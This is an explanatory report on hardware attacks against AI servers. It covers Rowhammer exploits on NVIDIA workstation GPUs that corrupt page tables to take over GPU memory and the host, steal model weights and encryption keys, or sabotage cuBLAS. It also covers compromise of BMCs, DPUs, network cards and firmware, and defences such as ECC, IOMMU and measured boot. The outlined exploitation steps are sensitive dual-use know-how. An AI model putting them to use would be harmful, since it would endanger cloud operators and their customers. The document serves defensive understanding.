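Switching an AI server from lazy to strict mode stops attacks that use old translations, but not attacks that use other weaknesses. NVIDIA's Grace processors, which normally use strict mode under Linux, still need separate protection against those other attacks.

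## Can an ordinary GPU program take over the host?

An ordinary GPU program can take over the host on several NVIDIA workstation cards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a GPU program with no special rights can change bits in GPU memory that it has no permission to write. One such change can give the program control of its own page table, then of all GPU memory, and finally of the host. The IOMMU stops some versions of the attack but not others.

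The attacker needs only the access of an ordinary account on a machine with a vulnerable card. The attack could come from a cloud customer who shares a GPU with others, or from harmful code inside software that a legitimate user runs. The published attacks work on cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstations. The largest AI models usually run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the evidence that the attacks work there is much weaker.

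### Changing memory without writing to it

Like Thunderhammer, these attacks use Rowhammer and only need to read memory the program is allowed to access, but they change bits in the GPU's own memory instead of the host's. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation drains a little charge from the cells in neighbouring rows. GDDR6 memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds to keep its data, but if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a cell in the next row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

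Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* that about 13,000 activations of one neighbouring row could change the weakest cells of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. When the rows on both sides were activated, 8,500 activations were enough. They cite about 139,000 for the older DDR3 memory. Smaller and more tightly packed cells have made the attack easier.

GDDR6 chips, like the DDR4 chips in the Thunderhammer tests, refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows early. This defence, called target row refresh, can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also activate decoy rows to use up that capacity. Each read from GPU memory takes around 300 nanoseconds, about five times as long as a typical read by a processor. This makes GPUs harder to attack than ordinary processors in one respect, because an attacker has to use many GPU threads at once and keep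 them in step with the memory's refreshes.

### What ECC can and cannot repair

Workstation cards such as the A6000 can use error-correcting code (ECC). NVIDIA doesn't publish its design, so Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked it out by causing errors and observing the results. The card appears to keep one extra byte of check data for every 16 bytes. What happens next depends on how many bits in that block have changed:

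| Changed bits | What the card does |
|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit, and the program continues |
| Two | Detects the error but cannot repair it, then stops every program on the GPU |
| Three | May mistake the damage for a single error, change a fourth bit and pass on the wrong data |

ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so many operators leave it off. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

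### From one bit to the host's memory

Each program on a GPU has its own page table, which the driver fills in. Each entry contains a page number, permission flags, and a field called the aperture, which indicates whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory.

Page tables occupy the same kind of cells as everything else in GPU memory, and the GPU doesn't check whether an entry still matches what the driver wrote.

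In outline, an attack has six steps:

1. The attacker tests the card to find bits that change when a program hammers the rows beside them.
2. The attacker gets the driver to place one of the attacker's own page tables over a weak bit. The driver normally keeps page tables away from programs' data. Once the first area for page tables is full, however, it takes more space from the pool that also holds ordinary data.
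3. The program hammers the neighbouring rows, which hold its own data, and one bit of a page number changes. For example, an entry for page 9 (1001 in binary) might now point to page 13 (1101).
4. The attacker arranges for another of the program's page tables to occupy page 13. The program can now edit that table as if it were ordinary data.
5. By editing entries, the program can read and write any page of GPU memory, including other users' data and code.
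6. The program changes the aperture of an entry from GPU memory to host memory. If the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, the entry can then point to any physical page of the host.

Most changed bits are useless for this purpose, because the bit must be part of a page number and the new number must point to a page the attacker can use. Hu and colleagues found that 9.2% of the changes they caused were suitable. An attacker who can change more bits will therefore find a usable one sooner.

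### Five attacks in fourteen months

The first attack on GDDR6 memory, described in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), damaged another user's AI models and did not touch page tables. It changed bits on an A6000 that several users shared by taking turns. Particle.news' *GPUHammer Attack Prompts Nvidia to Mandate ECC on GDDR6 AI GPUs* reports that a single changed bit could cut a model's accuracy from around 80% to under 1%. Models store weights with an exponent that sets their size, so changing one bit of the exponent can make a small weight enormous.

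GPUHammer changed only eight bits in four memory banks, the separate blocks into which a memory chip divides its rows. Those results came from one card, which could have been unusual, so Hu and colleagues tested 25. Bits changed on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of the eight RTX 6000 cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 bit changes per gigabyte.

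Hu and colleagues then used a changed bit to read and write all of the host's memory. This took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the time needed to find a suitable bit. Their method changed an average of 4.65 bits an hour across the vulnerable cards. If 9.2% of those changes are usable, an attacker would need a little over two hours on average to find one. In the demonstration, the victim program also printed the address of its secret, which a real attacker would have to search for.

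In *GeForge*, a separate group, Wan, Guo and colleagues, presented a way to forge GPU page tables. Tom's Hardware explains that the attack targets the page directory, a higher-level table that points to the page tables, so changing one entry replaces a whole page table. According to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026), GeForge caused up to 1,171 changes in memory on an RTX 3060, a cheaper consumer card, and gave the attacker administrator rights on the host.

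GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off. GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer, works with the IOMMU on. GPUThor, from the same group, can also defeat ECC.

| Attack | Cards on which bits changed | Changes per gigabyte on an A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Makes no difference | Ruined the accuracy of AI models |
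| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | 758 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all host memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Off | Administrator rights on the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Administrator rights on the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | On, for the A6000 only | On | Administrator rights on the host |

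Lin and colleagues collected these counts, which all come from tests with ECC off. The teams used different cards and test lengths, so small differences between the counts mean little.

### What GPUBreach stole and altered

The researchers tested GPUBreach on an A6000 in a workstation with an AMD processor. They hammered six memory banks and found 34 bits they could flip, nine of which suited the attack. The search took about 21 hours. Once they had a suitable bit, taking control of all GPU memory took 17 seconds on average.

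The hardest part was placing a page table in the vulnerable spot. NVIDIA doesn't document where its driver puts page tables, and the driver doesn't tell programs when it creates one. By studying the driver's behaviour, the researchers found that the timing of memory requests revealed when this happened. When GPU memory is full, the driver has to move data to host memory before it can create a new page table, and the attacker could detect the resulting delay. The attacker could then free the vulnerable spot just before the driver needed space.

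This method depends on unified virtual memory, a feature that lets the host and GPU use the same addresses and automatically moves data between them.

**Encryption keys.** The researchers first attacked cuPQC, an NVIDIA library that runs quantum-resistant encryption on GPUs. A private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, far too briefly for the attacker to copy the whole memory. The attacker therefore worked out in advance which pages might hold the key, watched for a change in the amount of free memory, and then copied only those pages. This recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts (4.4%). That rate is enough against a service that repeats the operation with the same key, but an attack on a key used only once would usually fail.

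**Model weights.** The researchers copied weights from a running language-model server in about a minute and a half. They tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters. They could identify a copied model's family by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros. They did not rebuild a working model from the copy and left that to future research. Rebuilding one mostly requires working out how the server arranges the weights, which should be manageable for an attacker who knows the software.

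**Program code.** The third target was cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs much of the arithmetic in AI models. The attacker changed one branch, an instruction that decides which code runs next. This cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The models' running times changed by less than 7%.

The library had 5,436 candidate branches, most of them useless for this attack. Trying 1,000 at random found nothing, but a systematic search found the right branch in under two hours. The attacker could do this search beforehand on another machine with the same software.

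The researchers call the code attack stealthy because it leaves the weights intact and users can't normally inspect code in GPU memory. A check of the weights would therefore pass, although anyone who tested the model would notice that nearly all its answers were wrong. A subtler change, such as one that affected only certain inputs, would be more worrying, but the researchers did not demonstrate one.

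### Why the IOMMU does not stop GPUBreach

When the IOMMU translates addresses, GPU page table entries that point to host memory contain device addresses instead of physical ones, so controlling the GPU page table no longer gives an attacker access to all of host memory.

NVIDIA's driver shares some buffers in host memory with the GPU so that the two can exchange messages. One buffer holds messages from the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the card that runs NVIDIA's firmware. Only this processor is supposed to write there. But the IOMMU only distinguishes between whole devices, so it treats a write from an attacker's GPU program the same as a write from NVIDIA's firmware.

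The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The GPU program changes a message in the shared buffer so that it gives a false length.
2. The driver checks that enough data has arrived, but not whether the data will fit in the private buffer where it is about to copy the message.
3. The driver copies too much. The excess overwrites the information beside the private buffer, including an address that the driver will soon write to.
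4. The driver writes a small value to an address in the kernel that the attacker has chosen.
5. The attacker uses this write to give an ordinary process administrator rights.

The GPU writes only where the IOMMU allows, and the driver then makes all the harmful writes. Thunderclap exploited a similar trust in devices but required the attacker to plug in special hardware, whereas GPUBreach needs only a program.

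The researchers found dozens of similar weaknesses in the driver, where it uses values from the GPU without checking them. In some of these places, NVIDIA's programmers had written checks, but only test versions of the driver include them, not the released one.

The researchers confirmed the flaw in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and it doesn't depend on the GPU model. They also exploited it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where they simulated the changed bits because they could not cause real ones. Any other flaw that let an attacker control a GPU's memory could therefore lead to the same result, even on a card that resists Rowhammer.

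The attack requires knowing the kernel's randomized location, which the researchers assumed an attacker could learn through other known methods. After the attack, the GPU stops working properly and needs a reset, which an operator might notice, but the host keeps running under the attacker's control.

How much an attacker gains depends on how the provider separates its customers. Containers separate customers' programs but run them on one operating system. If several customers' containers share a GPU, they also share its driver, so taking over the kernel the driver runs in exposes all of them. If each customer has a virtual machine with its own GPU, the driver normally runs inside that virtual machine. The attacker would then gain administrator rights over a system they probably already control, and would still have to break out of the virtual machine.

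### How GPUThor defeats ECC

Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted many of their activations. GPUThor activates those adjacent rows far more often. This had been difficult on GPUs because the memory controller merges repeated reads of the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the reads separate. They also found that the chip's protective refreshes happen less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

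The researchers tested four cards with ECC off and found between 72,000 and 377,000 changes per gigabyte. The paper says this is up to 23,500 times as many as earlier attacks caused, but that figure compares a particularly vulnerable A5000 with the A6000 in the original GPUHammer study. When the researchers ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many changes. The table shows how long a complete takeover of GPU memory took with ECC off, including the search for a usable bit.

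| Card | With GPUHammer's method | With GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

Almost all the time saved on the A6000 came from shortening the search for weak bits from 20.4 hours to about 20 seconds. These bits differ from card to card, so an attacker using the older method had to keep the same card for most of a day. With GPUThor, renting a card for a few minutes may be enough.

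More changes also make it more likely that two or three fall in the same 16-byte block, where ECC can't repair them. The researchers tested this on their own A6000 because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained administrator rights on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper supports this only for the A6000.

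Across four banks of that card, the researchers found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error changed three bits, but the card treated it as a harmless single error, so the program kept running with a corrupted page table. The attacker could then use the GPUBreach method to take over the host, even with the IOMMU on. The evidence that this works is one error in one card, but the A6000 has 384 banks, so it probably contains more such errors.

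Attackers can also use detected errors. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after such an error, and until then they can still use the corrupted page table. The researchers gained administrator rights on the host in less than 1 millisecond this way. The 10 milliseconds are too short for the GPUBreach method, so this version works only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

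ECC still makes the attack much slower. Each detected error disables the GPU until someone resets it, and the card then replaces the damaged row with a spare. The attacker therefore has to identify the weak bits one at a time, without triggering them together. This took about four days on the A6000, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The researchers also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which makes the layout of its memory easier to predict. Their result shows that a user of a machine can become its administrator with ECC on, but not that one customer can attack another on a busy shared card.

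Disabling the card is easier than taking over the host. With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU. Lin and colleagues cite an average recovery time of 0.3 hours for cloud servers and calculate that an attacker could make a server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours, one memory bank had its ninth such error, which made the card report itself as defective. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

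### Does this threaten data-centre GPUs?

The GPUs in a DGX B300 use HBM, which stacks memory chips beside the processor. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one HBM card, the A30, and no bits changed. Nor did any change on several other cards that cloud providers use for AI, including the A10, L4 and L40. They hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each card, using patterns designed for the A4000 to A6000, so a different pattern might still change bits.

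HBM is not immune in principle. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory study that caused Rowhammer bit flips in HBM2 chips. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include data-centre GPUs, among those that may be affected.

The newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memory chips support ECC inside the chip, in addition to any ECC the GPU provides. On the A100 and later server GPUs, an uncorrectable error stops only the program it affects, which limits the damage from deliberate crashes. Neither feature rules out an error with three changed bits. Researchers have already used Rowhammer on DDR5 host memory with ECC inside the chip.

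Sharing arrangements matter as well. *GPUBreach* lists the settings in which its attack applies:

| Setting | Does GPUBreach work? |
|---|---|
| ECC on | No, although GPUThor later overcame this on an A6000 |
| IOMMU on | Yes |
| Several users' programs running at once through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service | Yes |
| Unified virtual memory off | No |
| Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into separate hardware partitions | Unknown |
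| GPU confidential computing | Unknown |

Some virtual GPU products turn off unified virtual memory, which blocks this attack. Partitions and confidential computing leave the feature available, so they don't block the attack this way. Whether they block it another way matters to AI companies, because providers offer these settings to customers who need stronger separation.

The direct danger is therefore greatest for small and medium-sized models on workstation cards, especially when several customers share a card. Operators of HBM servers have less reason to fear Rowhammer, but their drivers may still have the flaws that GPUBreach exploits.

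### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA has mainly recommended ECC. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said the GPUHammer researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". NVIDIA gave Hu and colleagues the same advice. The advice was correct for the attacks known at the time, all of which relied on single-bit flips.

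The GPUBreach researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 reward. Their paper lists the driver versions they tested but names no version with a fix, so operators should ask NVIDIA whether their version still has the flaw, which turning on ECC would not repair.

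Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on April 29, 2026. The company asked them not to publish until August 25, and issued a new security notice on August 21, according to The Next Web.

### Defences against GPU Rowhammer

Operators can reduce the risk now by enabling ECC and IOMMU translation. ECC lengthens the attack from about a minute to several days, and IOMMU translation blocks GDDRHammer, GeForge and the faster of GPUThor's two methods against ECC. The Hacker News reports that the GPUThor researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers or running untrusted GPU programs.

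Monitoring can help because hammering with ECC on produces many corrected errors, and an operator could set an alarm for a sudden rise. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read the counter, so an attacker can use it to check whether the hammering is working.

NVIDIA could improve host security most by changing its driver. *GPUBreach* recommends that the driver copy and check every message from the GPU before using it. This would block the route to the host even if the IOMMU's shared buffers remained exposed. It would not protect other users' data on the GPU, because the attacker would already control GPU memory.

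The driver could protect that data by keeping page tables in a separate area, far from any memory that users can hammer. The separation has to follow the chip's physical layout, because a gap between addresses might not be a physical gap. Hu and colleagues found that rows with nearby addresses are often not physical neighbours, and that hammering could affect a row up to 15 positions away by address. Placing page tables at random locations would also make the attack harder, because it currently relies on the driver behaving predictably.

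The driver could also stop using small memory pages. GPUBreach would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory to create its page tables, which is more than most GPUs have. But moving data between the host and the GPU could take up to 256 times as long, which few AI operators would accept.

The remaining proposals need new hardware. The GPU could store a cryptographic check value with each page table entry and reject any entry that doesn't match its value. Unlike ECC, this would catch any number of changed bits, but it would leave ordinary data such as weights unprotected unless designers extended it to all memory.

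Memory chips could instead count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before the count becomes dangerous. Per-row activation counting, as this is called, addresses the cause of Rowhammer rather than one way of exploiting it, but both the chip and the memory controller have to support it. Hu and colleagues point to a related feature, already in the GDDR6 and DDR5 standards, that gives chips extra time for protective refreshes. The studies they cite found that processors with DDR5 memory did not use it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the GPU uses such a feature, not just whether its memory supports it.

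## Can management controllers, network cards and device firmware be turned against the host?

Yes, researchers have read and written a server's memory from its baseboard management controller (BMC), and have shown how to launch a DMA attack from an NVIDIA data processing unit (DPU). They altered the device's firmware, without adding hardware, to gain the memory access the device already had.

Altered firmware can also survive a reinstall of the operating system, which rewrites the host's drives but not the chips that hold the devices' own software. An attacker who gained administrator rights on the host through GPUBreach, for example, might use them to plant code in the BMC and return after the operator had wiped the server. Security tools on the host would have little chance of detecting the code because they run above the BMC, as InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at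 Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) explains. iLOBleed, malicious code that researchers found in HPE management controllers in 2021, faked firmware updates while staying in place.

### How a BMC connects to the host

A baseboard management controller (BMC) runs on standby power, so it starts before the host and keeps working when the host is off. In *Lights Out*, a set of slides on BMC security, Moore (2026) describes five links between the BMC and the host and notes that neither authenticates the other.

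An attacker who controls the BMC can use its remote console to type commands or to start the host from a virtual disk. Some BMCs can also rewrite the flash chip that holds the host's start-up firmware and settings. On Dell servers, the start-up firmware runs programs from virtual drives that the BMC supplies. Researchers have shown that the BMC can read and write host memory directly, but only on some servers.

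An IOMMU can restrict direct memory access but has no effect on the other routes. An attacker at the console could restart the server with the IOMMU turned off.

The host can also send commands to the BMC. OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, requires no login for commands that arrive over the internal link and treats them as coming from an administrator. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can therefore create a BMC account, unless the operator has restricted the link.

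### From a rented server into its BMC

Andrew Jeffery and four colleagues found a more serious problem in two common ASPEED management chips, the AST2400 and AST2500. The chips contain bridges that let the host reach the BMC's memory. Developers use these bridges to recover a BMC with broken firmware. According to *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), several of them are open when the chip starts. A program with administrator rights on the host can use them to read and change the BMC's memory or replace its firmware without a BMC password.

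This flaw gives the host access to the BMC's memory, not the reverse. It matters most in bare-metal clouds, where the customer administers the host but the provider owns the BMC. Firmware can close the bridges, but the setting for one of them blocks only writes, and one kind of BMC restart reopens them.

A customer who alters the BMC may be able to attack whoever rents the server next. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 and called it Cloudborne. The company's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* explains that the researchers made small changes to the BMC's firmware or added user accounts. If the provider didn't reinstall the firmware between customers, malicious changes could remain.

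Newer GPU clouds have similar problems. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026) tested several providers in *Too Close to the Metal*. They found BMCs exposed to the internet, with access to power control, the remote console, boot settings and firmware updates. As paying customers, they reached their own server's BMC, the network that connects the GPU servers, and shared storage.

On some NVIDIA systems, an attacker who controls the BMC can also take control of a second controller on the GPU board, the HGX Management Controller. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes a flaw in eight-GPU Hopper boards that may let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to this controller. GCVE (2025) lists the same kind of flaw in early firmware versions for GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Both entries list information disclosure and data tampering as possible results, but this is not evidence that anyone has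 read GPU memory this way.

### From the network into the BMC

An attacker who can reach a BMC over the network may not need a password. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in American Megatrends (AMI)'s MegaRAC BMC software, lets an attacker bypass the login by faking one header in a web request. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025 (*A Historic First*). In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), made it the first BMC flaw in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The listing is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, but not that they have used it to read host memory.

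In 2026, Moore scanned 125,430 management devices on the internet and 130,448 inside companies. Most were baseboard management controllers (BMCs), though not necessarily in AI servers. Flaws known before this research made 2.0% of the internet devices and 8.3% of the internal ones exploitable without a password. With the new flaws Moore reported, those shares rose to 22.9% and 29.2%.

Many other BMCs send a value calculated from the user's password before the user has authenticated, because IPMI 2.0, an older management standard, requires it. An attacker can test password guesses against this value on another computer, where no login limit applies. Nearly half of the internal devices sent the value.

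NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in AMI firmware and nine working exploits, including one that runs code on the BMC during a login attempt. NVIDIA's security team used the remote console to change the host's start-up options and obtain a command line, without a host password or direct memory access.

Secure Boot, which lets only approved software start, was off on that server. The team also found that the BMC could write to the host's start-up flash chip and confirmed that an attacker could use this access to turn Secure Boot off. An IOMMU would not have stopped either step.

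### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

A BMC should reject firmware that lacks the maker's signature, even if the person installing it has administrator rights. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes to make this work, according to the security company Binarly's *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026).

Each firmware image contains a table listing the parts that the signature covers. The BMC used the table in the uploaded image without checking that it was genuine. An attacker could move the original parts to an unused area, change the table to point to them, and put new code where the BMC would run it. The signature still matched because the BMC checked it against the original parts.

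Supermicro's first two fixes restricted what the table could contain, but both times Binarly's researchers found another arrangement that passed the check. On an X13SEM-F board, their altered code ran even with the hardware root of trust switched on. Supermicro released the third set of fixes in January 2026, and Ivanov confirmed that they blocked the known attacks on the two boards tested. However, Supermicro kept the same signing keys. On the X13SEM-F, the new check also runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already has full control of that system might be able to skip it.

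The attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the image. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* demonstrates lasting control of the BMC and describes access to the host only as a potential result.

### Which BMCs can read the host's memory?

The strongest evidence comes from iLO 4, the baseboard management controller (BMC) in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. The table lists control of each BMC separately from direct access to host memory.

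| BMC or flaw | Control of the BMC | Direct access to host memory |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED chips, CVE-2019-6260 | Full, from the host | Not shown |
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | Login bypass, from the network | Not shown |
| AMI firmware, NVIDIA's tests | Full | Not shown; the team took over the host through the console |
| Supermicro signature flaws | Lasting, for someone with BMC administrator rights | Not shown |
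| HPE iLO 4 | Full, from the network | Reading and writing |
| Dell iDRAC 8 | Full, from the network | None found |

Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes the iLO 4 attack. The researchers exploited a flaw in the controller's web server to install altered firmware, which let them read and write the host's physical memory through web requests. They then used this access with PCILeech, Frisk's DMA attack tool, which took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to find the Linux kernel in the host's memory and insert a module. They could read about 1 megabyte a second, which is slow for model weights but fast enough for encryption keys.

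*Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (Czarny, Gazet and Guinet, 2019) describes experiments that used the same access to recover NotPetya's encryption keys from the memory of a locked computer. NotPetya is malware that locks a computer by encrypting data on its drive.

Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, looked for a similar route on a Dell PowerEdge R730. Full control of its iDRAC 8 controller gave access to the screen, keyboard and virtual disks, but not to host memory through any of the components Iooss examined. A possible route remained through a small chip that manages part of the PCIe connection. The iDRAC loads this chip's firmware, and Iooss judged in the talk's slides that the chip could probably send DMA requests. Moore lists iDRAC beside iLO 4 as able to read host memory, which goes further than Iooss's findings.

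The attack takes more steps on Supermicro servers with ASPEED chips. According to Moore, the attacker has to run code on the BMC, clear the BMC's protection settings, allow it to start PCIe requests, and restart the host. This is harder on boards with the newer AST2600. The host's IOMMU can then block the requests, but the BMC can still reach any memory the host has mapped for it.

An iLO 4 can start direct-memory-access requests. An IOMMU that confined the iLO to its own buffers should have stopped Synacktiv's search for the kernel, but Synacktiv did not report testing this.

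### Network cards and data processing units

Network cards in AI clusters handle remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without using the other server's processor. The host registers the memory that remote computers may use, and the card checks that each request stays within it. Altered firmware could skip this check and give a remote attacker access to all the memory the card can reach. Even with the IOMMU translating addresses, that includes the registered memory, which may stay mapped for as long as a program runs.

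A DPU has its own operating system, which gives an attacker more software to target. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed Secure Boot on the BlueField-3, the DPU model in the DGX B300. They built the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that runs before the device's operating system, and then showed how to launch a DMA attack on the host.

They do not claim to defeat an IOMMU. An IOMMU in translating mode should confine the DPU to its mapped pages, unless the attacker also exploits a weakness such as falsely marked ATS requests. But no IOMMU stops the DPU from copying or changing unencrypted weights that pass through the DPU itself.

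Other flaws could let an attacker reach such a card remotely. In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65094, which lets a virtual machine user run code through the software that provides virtual network cards on BlueField-3. ThreatCluster's *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Allows Code Execution via Network Messages* (2026) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. Cyber Security News warns that the effects could spread beyond the part first attacked, a particular danger on servers shared by several customers. Another flaw, CVE-2025-23350, may let an attacker run code on ConnectX network cards and BlueField DPUs by sending crafted commands. PT Security's *PT-2026-54608 · Nvidia · Connect+1* lists no fixed version.

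In both cases, the attacker starts with control of the card. The effect on the host's memory then depends on the IOMMU and on how the host's drivers handle the card's data.

A card can also attack the host without DMA. Many cards carry an option ROM, a small program that the host runs during start-up. *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, Demirkapi's talk about renting GPUs from bare-metal clouds, described option ROM backdoors that survived reinstallation of the operating system. An IOMMU does not stop them, because the host's own processor runs the code. Secure Boot, if enabled, can block an unsigned option ROM.

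### Storage drives

Attackers have also altered drive firmware. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called Equation could reprogram hard drives so that the group's code survived reformatting. Older SATA drives rely on a separate controller to transfer data to memory. The NVMe drives in current AI servers start PCIe requests themselves, so altered firmware might use those requests to read host memory. This risk is inferred from how the drives work rather than from a demonstrated attack on an AI server.

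An IOMMU in translating mode should limit a compromised drive's memory requests to the pages mapped for it, but the drive could still return altered weights. To detect them, the host has to check the weights file against a signature or a hash (a short value calculated from the file's contents) stored where the drive can't change it.

### GPU firmware and the A100's fuses

On older NVIDIA GPUs, Zhu and colleagues could alter the microcode because the chip did not require a signature. On current GPUs, the driver loads firmware for the GPU System Processor, a small management processor on the card. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running this firmware. An attacker who controls the host can replace the firmware file, but the GPU should reject the replacement.

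Signed firmware can still have flaws, because a signature only shows who approved it. An attacker may not need to alter the firmware, either. GPUBreach forged the management processor's messages to the driver and left the processor's code unchanged.

Chips store some permanent security settings in fuses, tiny parts that a maker can "blow" once to record a value. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a CMP 170HX card could blow fuses on its A100-class chip. NVIDIA sold the card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has the same GA100 chip as the A100, but NVIDIA had used fuses to disable much of it.

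Kate briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage so that it malfunctioned at the right moment, a method called voltage glitching. This made it possible to blow any fuse. On these chips, blowing certain fuses removes restrictions instead of adding them. The changes had several effects:

- Usable memory rose from 8 gigabytes to 80.
- The card ran about 1.2 times as fast as an ordinary A100, because more of its processing units were on.
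- Two cards could communicate over NVLink.

The attack requires physical access to the card and its power supply, so a supplier or technician could carry it out, but a cloud customer could not do so by running a program. A firmware update can't reverse a blown fuse. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing, and another researcher had found it independently.

These results concern memory size, speed and connections. They are not evidence that an attacker could read another user's weights, extract keys or run unsigned firmware. They still justify a closer look, because NVIDIA also uses fuses for security features.

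### Signatures, roots of trust and identity checks

The simplest protection is to keep attackers from reaching the BMC. Moore advises operators to turn off IPMI, disable the host's internal link to the BMC, and put each BMC on its own network segment where possible. A bare-metal provider should also reinstall device firmware between customers.

Signed updates are the next defense, but they protect only what the signature covers. Moore found a BMC that restores its settings from an unsigned file. An attacker can use that file to add a program that runs every time the BMC starts. This doesn't change the firmware, and a reset doesn't remove the program.

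**A hardware root of trust** starts firmware checks from code that an attacker can't rewrite. According to NVIDIA, code built into BlueField chips compares the public signing key with a hash stored in fuses. It then verifies the first piece of firmware, and each piece verifies the next before running it. Flaws in the later checks can still defeat this protection. Lyakhov and Michael got past Secure Boot on a BlueField-3, and Binarly's altered code ran on a Supermicro board with its root of trust enabled.

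In **measured boot**, each startup stage calculates a hash of the next stage and stores it in protected hardware before running that stage. A remote server can compare these hashes with an approved list and refuse to trust a machine that doesn't match. This can reveal altered firmware that passed a faulty signature check, as long as the code that does the measuring is sound. It does not reveal an attacker who takes over a device after it has started.

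Some operators use a DPU to check the host. Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes a system in which a BlueField-3 DPU verifies the host's firmware and operating system before the host may join the network. A compromised host can't interfere with this check as easily as with one it runs itself. But if an attacker has installed a bootkit on the DPU, the operator can't rely on the result.

**SPDM** (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard that lets a host check a device's identity. The device holds a private key, and its maker supplies a certificate for that key. The host sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key. The host can also request signed hashes of the device's firmware. The signature is much stronger evidence of identity than the identity numbers that Ruytenberg copied in the Thunderspy attacks, because an impostor needs the private key to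 produce it.

SPDM does not restrict what a device can do, so the host still needs an IOMMU. A genuine card with flawed firmware will pass the check unless the operator rejects that firmware version. If the link is not encrypted, an attacker could also place hardware between a genuine card and its slot, let the card pass the check, and then tamper with the data.

The BMC, which often performs these checks, queries each component on the server's management bus for information about itself. Moore found that BMC software can mishandle false lengths in the replies, so a compromised network card or GPU might be able to attack the controller that is supposed to check it.

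**Caliptra** is a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and other devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project, and its design is open for outside researchers to inspect. A Caliptra block measures the device's firmware and isolates the device's identity key from the rest of the chip, so an attacker who takes over the main firmware should not be able to copy the key. Operators can't add Caliptra to chips they already own, and Caliptra doesn't fix flaws in the firmware it measures.

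## How does confidential computing extend protection to GPUs?

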